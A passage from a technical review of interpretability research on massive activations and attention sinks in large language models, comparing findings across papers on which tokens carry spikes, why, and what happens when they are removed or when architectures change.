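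Oh and colleagues trace the massive activations in Phi-3-mini to layer 3, while Shi and colleagues trace them to layer 2. Yu and colleagues list three super weights in layer 3 and three more in layer 5. This supports layer 3, and the layer 5 group is consistent with the additional amplifications that Oh and colleagues saw in this model family.

### Does a collapse identify the source?

If a model collapses when weights are zeroed, it depended on those weights. The collapse doesn't show that the weights produce the massive activations, or that losing those activations caused the damage, because the rows that Oh and colleagues zeroed also process ordinary tokens. Tracing, by contrast, can show that entry 7890 supplies the large value on dimension 2533, but not that the model depends on that value.

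Deleting a block can point to the wrong layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first layer's feed-forward output for the start token in Llama-3-8B prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth. Yet Oh and colleagues traced this model's massive activations to layer 2. The two papers may number the layers differently. If they don't, the first layer's block probably prepares the token for the second layer to amplify, so deleting it prevents the sinks even though it writes no massive activation itself.

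A better test is to remove the weights and then measure the activations. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, the massive activation shrank by 75%, so that weight causes most of it and other weights supply the rest. Su and colleagues showed that removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations entirely. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a text repeats one word many times, the repeated tokens also develop vectors of very large norm, and that zeroing a few "sink neurons" sharply reduces those norms.

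These experiments show that the weights produce the values. To test whether losing these values ruins the model, Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight, then restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of what the model had lost. Perplexity on WikiText was still 721.

Even that partial recovery may be overstated, because the restored model's scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places. This would be surprising in a model that still predicts text so badly, and it may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

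Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight works only partly through the massive activation. Removing this one down-projection weight can change only dimension 3968 of that layer's output. If the researchers restored the first token's value exactly, that token's hidden state matched the intact model's, and all the remaining damage must have come from dimension 3968 on other tokens.

Some of those tokens may also carry massive activations. LLaMA2-7B has them on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. If Llama-7B does too, restoring a single value would have left the second spike token impaired, and massive activations could account for much more than 43% of the loss. Alternatively, the super weight may make small contributions on many ordinary tokens that together affect the model's performance. Restoring dimension 3968 on only the spike tokens, and then on only the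 ordinary tokens, would distinguish between these explanations.

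## Why do massive activations fall on the first token and the first delimiter?

The feed-forward block of the emergence layer applies the same weights to every token, but it produces massive activations for only a few tokens in a text. The input vectors of those tokens must therefore be unusual. In most models, these tokens include the first one. In some models they also include delimiters (punctuation marks and line breaks), and in a few they include short words such as "and" and "of".

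### Three groups of models

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by which tokens carry massive activations. They ran their main experiments without a start token, so the first token was an ordinary word or part of one.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
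| First token, delimiters and certain words with little meaning | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In LLaMA2-7B, a text without a full stop or line break has only two massive activations, both on the first token. LLaMA2-70B also has them on some number tokens, such as the "2" in a year. In Mixtral, the affected tokens in a 4,096-token text are mostly near the beginning.

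The three LLaMA2 models fall into three different groups, so a model's family doesn't determine which tokens have massive activations. Fine-tuning for chat mostly leaves these tokens unchanged, although Mixtral's chat version no longer has massive activations on line breaks.

### Nearly any token works in first place

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether it matters which token comes first. They placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position and counted how many became spike tokens.

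| Model | Vocabulary items | Spike tokens when first | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

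The same tokens rarely become spike tokens later in a text, so in these models position matters far more than the word. The exceptions are mainly characters from scripts that seldom appear in the training data. Their embeddings are still close to their random initial values, probably because training seldom updated them.

### What attending only to itself does

Because the first token can attend only to itself, softmax gives it a weight of 1 on itself in every head, whatever its query and key are. Each head simply returns the token's own value vector, and the block's output becomes

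$$\text{Attention}(x_1) = \sum_i W_O^{(i)}\, W_V^{(i)}\, x_1 = W_{VO}\, x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token's normalized vector, and $W_V^{(i)}$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $i$. Together, these matrices act as a single matrix, $W_{VO}$, which is the same for every text. A later token's output mixes value vectors from many tokens and changes with the text.

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed matrix turns the first token's vector toward the trigger direction, which the feed-forward block then amplifies.

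But a fixed matrix can't turn every vector toward the same direction. If it turns $x$ toward the trigger direction, it turns $-x$ the opposite way, and the gate blocks $-x$. The mechanism works on more than 98% of the vocabulary, probably because trained embeddings share a component that the matrix turns toward the trigger direction. That would also explain the exceptions, since an embedding close to its random starting value would lack this component.

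The feed-forward block of layer 1 may also help distinguish the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* reports that in LLaMA2, the first attention block already moves first tokens and later tokens into separate regions. It also reports that a single gate entry, number 912, in the next feed-forward block separates the two groups perfectly.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, worked out how mixing changes the length of the attention output. They assume that every value vector has length one and consists of a part $\alpha u$ that all tokens share and a random part of its own. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

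$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so the length is 1. Suppose that $\alpha^2$ is 0.5 and a later token spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens. The squared weights then sum to 0.1, which gives a squared length of 0.55 and a length of about 0.74. The length is smaller because the individual parts largely cancel, while the shared parts add up.

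The measured lengths follow the same trend. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the output of the first attention block has an average length of 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second, 0.66 for the ninth and 0.59 for the 65th. But the first and second tokens differ by only about 6%, which is far too little to explain why one develops massive activations and the other doesn't, so the direction of the output must matter more than its length.

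Peng and colleagues' assumptions imply that the first token's output has a less consistent direction than a later token's. A later token's output is an average, which shrinks the individual parts and keeps the shared one. In the example above, its cosine with the shared direction is about 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the first token. Peng and colleagues argue the reverse, on the grounds that the first token's output is unmixed. If first tokens in a trained model do point in a consistent direction, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the learned output matrix or the feed-forward block of layer 1.

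### Making a later token behave like the first

If the first token is special because it attends only to itself, a later token under the same restriction should become special too. Li and colleagues tested this in LLaMA2-7B by preventing the eleventh token from attending to any earlier token. They did not restrict later tokens. The eleventh token became a new attention sink, and the same kind of intervention also worked in Llama-3-8B. The published plots show how much attention the token received, not its hidden-state values, so they are indirect evidence about massive activations.

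Li and colleagues attribute the effect to variance. They fed LLaMA2-7B random tokens and found that the output of the attention block in layer 2 varies much more from text to text at the first position than at later ones. But a feed-forward block processes one vector at a time, so its output can depend on how far that vector lies from the average, but not on the variance across texts.

Another of their experiments fits this reading. They took a later token's mixed value vector $o$ and increased its distance from the average vector $\mu$ by a factor $\lambda$:

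$$o' = \mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$$

A large enough $\lambda$ turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole vector by the same factor did not. Increasing the vector's norm is therefore not enough to create a sink.

Repeated words are a more natural test. When a text repeats one word many times, the later copies attend mostly to other copies of the same word. Averaging identical value vectors returns the same vector, so the result is nearly what the word would get by attending only to itself. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* proves that the last copy's representation approaches that of the word alone as the number of copies grows. In LLaMA2, the output of the first attention block was already close to this limit after a few hundred copies of words such as "cat" and "the". This explains why repeated tokens also develop vectors of very large norm. Clusters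 of similar tokens also produced attention sinks in the paper's experiments, so the copies need not be exact.

The explanation may not apply to GPT-2, which adds position information directly to each token's vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's first-token sink to a learned bias in the queries, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position information, and the structure of the key projection. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. GPT-2 can thus identify the first position from its position information. The paper concludes that attention sinks have no universal mechanism.

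### How a full stop can resemble the first token

A delimiter such as a full stop can attend to everything before it, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in many early heads delimiters attend mostly to themselves, regardless of the context. Each of those heads then returns little more than the delimiter's own value vector, as it would for a first token. The same fixed matrices turn the delimiter's vector toward the trigger direction, and the feed-forward block amplifies it.

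The researchers trace this behaviour to RMSNorm. Delimiter embeddings point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned weight vector, so delimiters have longer vectors than other tokens after normalization.

A longer vector can make a token attend more to itself because the token's score with itself uses that vector twice, once for the query and once for the key. Tripling the vector's length multiplies that score by nine, but multiplies the token's scores with other tokens by only three. This helps only if the token's score with itself is already positive.

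A full stop doesn't have to attend only to itself for its attention output to be nearly as long as the first token's. If it gives itself 90% of its attention, the sum of squared weights in Peng and colleagues' formula is at least 0.81. With $\alpha^2$ at 0.5, the length of its output is then about 0.95, compared with 1 for the first token.

Oh and colleagues observed that full stops receive a lot of attention in the early layers of five models, before the usual attention sinks form. In two of these models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, the full stop never develops massive activations, so early attention is evidently not enough to produce them. The token's vector must also end up close to the trigger direction, and the weights that determine this differ between models.

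### Why only the first full stop?

Given the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on "Summer" and on the first full stop but not on the second. The published work doesn't establish why.

If self-attention alone determined where massive activations fall, both full stops should have them, because they have the same embedding. The second full stop can also attend to the first, but this should make little difference in layer 1, where the two have identical value vectors and averaging them gives the same vector.

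The second full stop also has more earlier tokens to attend to. This could explain why Mixtral's spike tokens lie mostly near the beginning of long texts. It is a less convincing explanation for LLaMA2-7B, where the second full stop gets no massive activation even when it comes only a few words after the first, while the first still gets one in long texts.

The massive activations on the first full stop can't be what suppresses them on the second either, because the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes them after the attention blocks of layers 1 and 2 have run. If the first full stop does suppress the second, it must do so through ordinary values, most likely in layer 2, where the two vectors are no longer identical. Blocking attention from the second full stop to the first in layer 2 alone would test this.

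### Moving the start token

Oh and colleagues ran a short text beginning with "Summer" through several models, without a start token and with one at the front, in the middle or at the end. The middle and end positions both came after the first full stop. For each version, the researchers recorded the hidden state in a middle layer.

| Model | Spike tokens without a start token | With a start token in front | Does a start token later in the text become a spike token? |
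|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | "Summer" and the first full stop | Start token and the first full stop | No |
| LLaMA2-13B | "Summer" | Start token | No |
| Llama-3-8B and 70B | "Summer" | Start token | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini and medium | "Summer" | Start token | No |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral | First full stop | Start token | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | None | Start token | Yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | None that stands out | Start token | No |

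A start token at the front has massive activations in every model the researchers tested, so they used it for the rest of their work. The trigger differs between models, though. LLaMA2 and Phi-3 produce massive activations at the first position, whichever token is there, but not at a start token that comes later. Gemma-2-2B and 9B produce them at the start token wherever it is, but not at an ordinary first word. Llama-3 produces them at the first position and at a start token anywhere.

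Self-attention at the first position explains why the first token has massive activations in LLaMA2 and Phi-3. It doesn't explain why Llama-3's start token also produces them in the middle of a text, where it can attend to other tokens. The start token may attend mostly to itself, as delimiters do, or its embedding may already lie close enough to the trigger direction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

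In Mistral-7B, one token can also prevent another from becoming a spike token. The first full stop loses its massive activations when the start token comes before it, but both tokens have them when the start token comes after it. This fits how attention works, because the full stop can attend to the start token only if the start token comes first. As in LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations emerge in layer 2, so the start token must affect the full stop through its ordinary values, before they become massive.

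### The disagreement over Mistral

The two groups disagree about where massive activations occur in Mistral-7B and Mixtral without a start token. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the first token among the spike tokens in both models. Oh and colleagues found massive activations on the first full stop but not on the first token in either model, and they note the contradiction.

A difference in software or model version is an unlikely cause. Both groups used version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, and Oh and colleagues used the code that Sun, Chen and colleagues published. Oh and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent. Its appendix on attention sinks lists both "Summer" and the first full stop as sink tokens in Mistral-7B and Mixtral, but its appendix on the start token says Mistral-7B has no sink at the first position.

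Peng and colleagues tested many more texts, running 1,024 samples of up to 64 tokens with and without the start token. They calculated the share of attention heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention.

| Model | All layers, with start token | All layers, without | From layer 3, with start token | From layer 3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
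| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, removing the start token weakens the sink only in the first two layers. In later layers, an ordinary first word attracts about as much attention as the start token did. In Mistral-7B, removing the start token almost eliminates the sink at the first position in every layer.

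These results support Oh and colleagues' account, though they concern a later version of the model and measure attention. Some words may still become spike tokens at the start of a text in Mistral-7B, even if "Summer" does not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran their vocabulary test only on Llama and Qwen models, and repeating it on Mistral-7B without a start token would show whether any words do.

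Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral's training explains the difference. In sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so later tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one. The researchers argue that Mistral therefore never learned to use the first position in general and relies on the start token's embedding instead. A weakness of this hypothesis is that the start token is normally at the first position too, so it moves outside the window just as early, yet Mistral relies on it heavily.

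The first token attends only to itself in every causal model, but in Mistral-7B an ordinary first word doesn't seem to reach the trigger direction. So although attending only to itself gives a token a distinctive vector, the model's weights must also have learned to amplify that vector.

### Why training might favour these tokens

The mechanism explains how a trained model singles out certain tokens, but not why training would favour those tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first token is the only one that every later token can attend to, so it is a convenient place to store values used throughout the text. Delimiters and words such as "of" carry little meaning, so the model loses little information when massive activations dominate their vectors.

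*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) offers some support for the idea that visibility matters. The study inserted a fixed token at a chosen position throughout pretraining and checked where the attention sink formed. When the token was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the sink returned to the first token. The tokens before the inserted one cannot attend to it, so it would be a poor place for a sink that they also need.

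However, visibility can matter only during training, because in Li and colleagues' masking experiment, the eleventh token became a sink in a trained model even though the first ten tokens couldn't attend to it. Visibility also doesn't explain why massive activations in LLaMA2-7B fall on the first full stop, which may come many words into a text.

The idea that these tokens have little meaning to lose fits the delimiters and short words in the third group of models. It fits the first token less well, because in the Llama and Qwen models nearly any word in that position becomes a spike token, however meaningful it is. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the first few layers may pass a token's meaning on to other tokens before the massive activations appear. In LLaMA2-7B, only the attention blocks of layers 1 and 2 could do this.

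## What changes in a model when its massive activations are removed?

Setting massive activations to zero ruins a trained model, but setting them to their average value makes almost no difference. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this in two LLaMA2 models by overwriting the values once, in the hidden state where they first appear (after layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model). This changes at most four numbers in the 7B model and two in the 13B model. They measured perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five tests where guessing would score about 40%.

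| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 (books) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

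Both models do slightly worse than guessing when the values are set to zero. A single correct token with a probability of zero makes perplexity infinite, so the infinite perplexities don't measure the extent of the damage.

As a control, the researchers set the same number of roughly median-sized activations to zero, which did no harm. But this is a weak control, because changing 0.2 to zero alters the hidden state far less than changing 2,622 to zero.

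Fahradyan and colleagues made a similar comparison in smaller models and found less severe damage. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest activations reduced next-token accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6%. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. These models have large activations on every token, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for LLaMA2.

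### Why the average works as well as the real value

Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the massive activations over 100 RedPajama texts, then replaced the actual values with those averages on other texts. This changed perplexity by at most 0.02, so the models apparently don't use the small differences in these values between texts. The researchers compare massive activations to the bias term $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, where $b$ is the same for every input $x$.

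The massive activations also vary little to begin with. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest has a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of the mean's size. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation is about 5.5% of the mean's size for both of the largest values. Ordinary activations vary much more relative to their size. In LLaMA2-7B, an activation at the top 1% of magnitudes has a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

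RMSNorm makes the result less surprising. If both massive activations on a token grow by 5%, the normalized vector stays almost the same, so later blocks could hardly use the difference. The test with averages therefore mostly confirms that the models don't use variation that normalization largely removes.

The values are nearly constant, but their locations can vary between texts because one of the spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B is the first full stop or line break. The test doesn't change these locations.

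### From massive activations to attention sinks

Removing massive activations changes values at only one or two tokens, yet the model's predictions fail across whole texts. Only attention carries information between tokens, so most of the damage must pass through the attention blocks.

Each attention block first normalizes its input, which makes the spike tokens' vectors almost identical. In the LLaMA2-7B example from the beginning, the two massive activations have nearly the same ratio on both tokens. Leaving the learned weights aside, RMSNorm therefore turns both pairs into about 55 and 33, with everything else close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens in this model pointed in various directions before the emergence layer's feed-forward block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

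A head computes a token's key from this normalized vector. With only two large entries left, the key of any spike token is approximately

$$k \approx c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two normalized values, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the vectors of key weights for the two spike dimensions. All four are nearly the same for every text, so the key is too. Llama models then rotate the key according to the token's position, but this doesn't change its length.

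A head can learn queries that match this fixed key. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the attention scores over all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. In the layers after the massive activations appeared, many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores with spike tokens were slightly positive. Softmax turns such a gap into a large difference in attention. If a token has a score of 1 with the sink and −4 with each of 20 other tokens, 88% of its attention goes to the sink. From layer 3 onward, the two spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B received most of the attention.

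Not every head has a sink, even though all heads in a layer receive the same normalized vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries. In a head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, while in a head without one they are about equally close to both. The published comparison shows only one head of each kind, in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot that can distort distances, so it illustrates the explanation but is a weak test of it.

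The spike tokens' value vectors are also nearly constant. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output of each token $k$ into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in C} p_i^k v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_i^k v_i$$

Here $p_i^k$ is the attention from token $k$ to token $i$, $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $C$ contains the two spike tokens, "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was almost identical for every token and similar for other texts, so attention to the spike tokens adds nearly the same vector to every token.

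This constant may be small. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes the start token's value vectors as having near-zero length. A head that attends mostly to that token would add very little to the residual stream, which would let the model switch the head off for a given input.

### Removing the write to the first token

The same paper tested whether sinks depend on massive activations by removing only the feed-forward block's contribution to the start token. The start token kept its attention output, and all other tokens kept both outputs. If $h$ is the start token's vector on entering the layer, its new hidden state is

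$$h + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

The researchers measured the sink rate, which is the share of heads in a layer where the start token receives at least 30% of the attention on average. They also measured how widely the hidden states spread over different directions. For this, they took the table of hidden states at one depth, with one row per token, and calculated its singular values $\sigma_j$, which give its size along a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

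$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

An entropy near zero means that nearly all of the table's squared size lies along one direction. The paper calls this compression.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, where the researchers removed the write in the first layer.

| Measure in Llama-3-8B | Intact | Write removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |
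| Entropy | Falls to 0.02 bits | Stays at 0.4 to 0.5 bits |
| Start token's norm compared with other tokens | 100 to 1,000 times as large | At most about twice as large |

The effect on entropy follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the start token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The paper proves that the largest singular value satisfies

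$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the start token's. Even if $\alpha$ is zero, the share of the main direction, $p_1$, is at least $M/(M+R)$. The first token in the LLaMA2-7B example has a squared norm of about 9.3 million. An ordinary token with 4,096 entries of about 0.2 has a squared norm of about 164. With 100 such tokens, $p_1$ is at least 0.998, whatever those tokens represent. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the ordinary tokens have lost any information.

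No such theorem covers attention sinks, so their disappearance is more informative, but it is also less consistent. The paper reports that in some cases sinks persisted even though the hidden states were no longer compressed. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the start token's norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later.

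Two other models needed more than one removal. The researchers removed the write in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2-7B and in layers 1 and 6 to 8 of Pythia-410M. In models that build up massive activations in several stages, removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, while removing all of them eliminated it.

In Pythia-410M, the researchers also limited how large the start token's massive activations could get, which leaves the block's ordinary values in place. As they lowered the limit, entropy rose and sinks generally weakened, though sinks changed less predictably than entropy. This is better evidence that the size of the massive activations matters.

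### Changing one number in the block's input

Changing a single entry before the massive activations form also reduces attention to the first token. In the sweep described earlier, Mao and colleagues lowered dimension 894 of the first token's input in Llama-3.2-1B, and that token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. The whole drop came between −2.5 and −7.5. It was similar in all ten sentences they tested, with a standard deviation below 0.03 throughout.

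RMSNorm can explain why the change is so abrupt. Suppose the first token has one massive activation and its other 2,047 entries are all about 0.2. A massive activation of 400 accounts for more than 99.9% of the vector's squared length, and one of 100 still accounts for 99%. After normalization the two vectors are nearly the same, so the first token's key hardly changes until the massive activation is quite small.

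The first token's remaining share of 0.46 is probably still more than an even share, even though its massive activations had disappeared. If every token divided its attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens, the first token would receive an average of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence and 0.18 in a twenty-token one. Something else about its vector may draw attention, as Shi and colleagues suspected when they saw a sink in the emergence layer itself.

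### Hiding the values from attention

In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues set some dimensions of the first token's attention input to zero in the layers after the massive activations appear. They compared three ways of choosing the dimensions: at random, by the size of the activation, and by the size of the learned RMSNorm weight. The last is their own method, WeMask.

They masked 10% of dimensions for ARC-Challenge and 50% for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. These were the shares that had worked best for WeMask on each test. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Challenge and 50% on PIQA.

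| Masked dimensions | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Random | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| Largest activations | 29.1% | 49.2% |
| Largest RMSNorm weights | 87.5% | 81.0% |

Masking the largest activations reduced both scores to about the level of guessing. Masking every dimension of the first token's input gave almost the same result on ARC-Challenge, 29.7%. Attention therefore seems to need little from this token beyond its largest 10% of dimensions.

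The damage from random masking fits this explanation if the masked dimensions differ from layer to layer. A 10% mask would then hide any given spike dimension in about a tenth of the layers, and a 50% mask in about half. Accuracy fell most of the way to random guessing on PIQA, where half the dimensions were masked, but stayed well above it on ARC-Challenge, where only a tenth were.

It is less clear why WeMask does no harm. Shi and colleagues present it as a way to make attention more flexible by suppressing the dominant dimensions of the massive activation. If it removed those dimensions, it should cause the same collapse as masking the largest activations, but the model still scored 86.3% on ARC-Challenge with 70% of dimensions masked. The spike dimensions probably have small RMSNorm weights at the attention input, so WeMask doesn't mask them until it masks nearly everything. Checking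 which dimensions it masks would settle the question.

The benefit of WeMask is small and doesn't appear in every model. In Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of dimensions raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applying the mask without further training slightly lowered the score on all five tests. The comparison still shows that a model can lose many dimensions of the first token's attention input without harm if they are the right ones.

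Shi and colleagues also found that WeMask weakens attention sinks without eliminating them, and they argue that this is better than removing them completely. For comparison, they suppressed sinks by adding gates to the attention blocks during fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B then scored 84.8% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 86.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. They acknowledge that adding gates so late may disrupt what the model has already learned, so the result doesn't show that a model trained with gates from the start needs sinks.

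Another of their results suggests much of the damage comes from removing the values without letting the model adjust. When they masked every dimension of the first token's attention input without further training, average accuracy on five tests was 37.9%. Fine-tuning the model with the same mask in place raised this to 62.2%, about two points below the unmasked model. The other weights can evidently adapt to losing this input, at least on these tests. Similarly, models trained from scratch with other forms of normalization can have sinks without massive activations.

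### Why a model might need them

One proposed purpose of massive activations is to limit how much tokens mix. Each attention block adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and too much of this over many layers could make the vectors hard to tell apart. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that attention is spread over many tokens in early layers and becomes much more concentrated when massive activations appear, which fits this idea.

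*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that attention sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the ordinary ones.

In the earlier example with 20 ordinary tokens, a token that gives 88% of its attention to the sink has only 12% left for the others, so it takes in little from them and a great deal from the sink. If the sink's value vector carried ordinary information about the first word, that information would spread to every token. A massive activation prevents this by making the normalized vector, and therefore the value vector, nearly constant.

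The same paper reports that sinks can return after massive activations are completely suppressed, if the researchers also remove the sink token's value vector. This counts against the view that a sink always needs a massive activation to give it a distinctive key. Removing a value vector can't change the attention scores in the same layer, because those depend only on queries and keys. It must affect later layers by changing what the other tokens receive.

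Changes to the first token's value vector may also explain part of the collapse in the LLaMA2 models. When the massive activations are set to zero, RMSNorm scales up the first token's other entries, and the token's value vector is no longer the usual constant. Heads that still attend to the first token would then add an unusual vector to every other token, which could disrupt the queries and keys in later layers. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and also removing the first token's value vectors would show how much of the damage comes from this change.

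Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations have a different benefit, making predictions more stable under small input changes designed to cause errors. In their Shakespeare model, 59.4% of predictions stayed the same under these changes. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced this to 2.0%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57.3%. But zeroing the largest activations also damages ordinary predictions, and a damaged model could be less stable for other reasons. They argue mathematically that a very large entry keeps a vector far from the points where the network's response changes abruptly. The proof leaves out attention and normalization, so it may not apply to models where RMSNorm rescales the vector before every block.

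## Would massive activations appear in a model built differently?

Large activations appear in nearly every design researchers have tried, but some designs make them more than 90% smaller without worsening the model's predictions. The best evidence comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained the same model from scratch many times, changing one design choice each time.

Their baseline is a Llama-style model with the same dimensions as LLaMA2-7B. They trained each version on 100 billion tokens of web text. (The 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens in their list of settings come to only 10 billion, probably because a zero is missing.) For each version they reported perplexity, the largest activation, and the "sink ratio", which is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

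Small differences between designs mean little, because the paper gives only one figure for each, and the baseline's largest value ranged from 1,447 to 12,275 when only the learning rate or weight decay was changed. The paper also gives no medians, so readers can't check whether the smaller values are still 1,000 times the median.

### Replacing the feed-forward block

The researchers tried three replacements for the gated SwiGLU block. The first is the older design, which has no gate and applies GELU, a function much like SiLU, between two matrices. The second is a single matrix with no such function. The third replaces all the feed-forward blocks with attention blocks.

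| Feed-forward block | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| GELU, no gate | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Attention only | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |

The GELU result is surprising because the quadratic growth behind LLaMA2-7B's massive activations depends on a gate.

A gate makes a huge output easier to produce, but it isn't essential. Ignoring the normalization's learned weights, a normalized vector in this model has length 64. For one intermediate entry to write 3,369 without a gate, the length of its row times its outgoing weight must be at least 3,369/64, or about 53. With a gate, the product of the two row lengths and the outgoing weight need only reach 3,818/4,096, or about 0.93. An ungated block can still produce the value by spreading it across many entries. A hundred would be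 enough if each had a row length times outgoing weight of about 0.53.

This also complicates the earlier finding that sigmoid gates lead to much smaller outliers. The outputs of sigmoid-gated blocks and ungated GELU blocks both grow in proportion to their input, yet activations in the GELU model reached 3,369, so the rate of growth can't fully explain why sigmoid gates reduce outliers.

In the linear and attention-only models, the values build up over many layers. RMSNorm gives every block an input of standard length, so a linear block can only add a similar amount however large the residual stream has grown. If the attention-only model has 64 blocks, like the baseline, an average contribution of 10 from each would bring one dimension to 640.

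Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the type of feed-forward block strongly affects how efficiently a model produces massive activations but isn't their main cause. This is compatible with the tracing results, since a model trained without a nonlinear feed-forward block can still produce large values, though more slowly.

A nonlinear feed-forward block doesn't guarantee a sudden rise either. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, point out that massive activations accumulate gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT, which both have ordinary nonlinear blocks.

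### Changing the normalization

The baseline normalizes the input of each block and adds the block's output to the residual stream as it is. "Sandwich" normalization adds a second RMSNorm on the output:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{RMSNorm}\left(F(\text{RMSNorm}(h))\right)$$

where $F$ is the attention or feed-forward block. Leaving the learned weights aside, no entry of a normalized output can exceed 64, so no block can write a value in the thousands on its own. A variant keeps the output norm but, on the input side, normalizes only the queries and keys.

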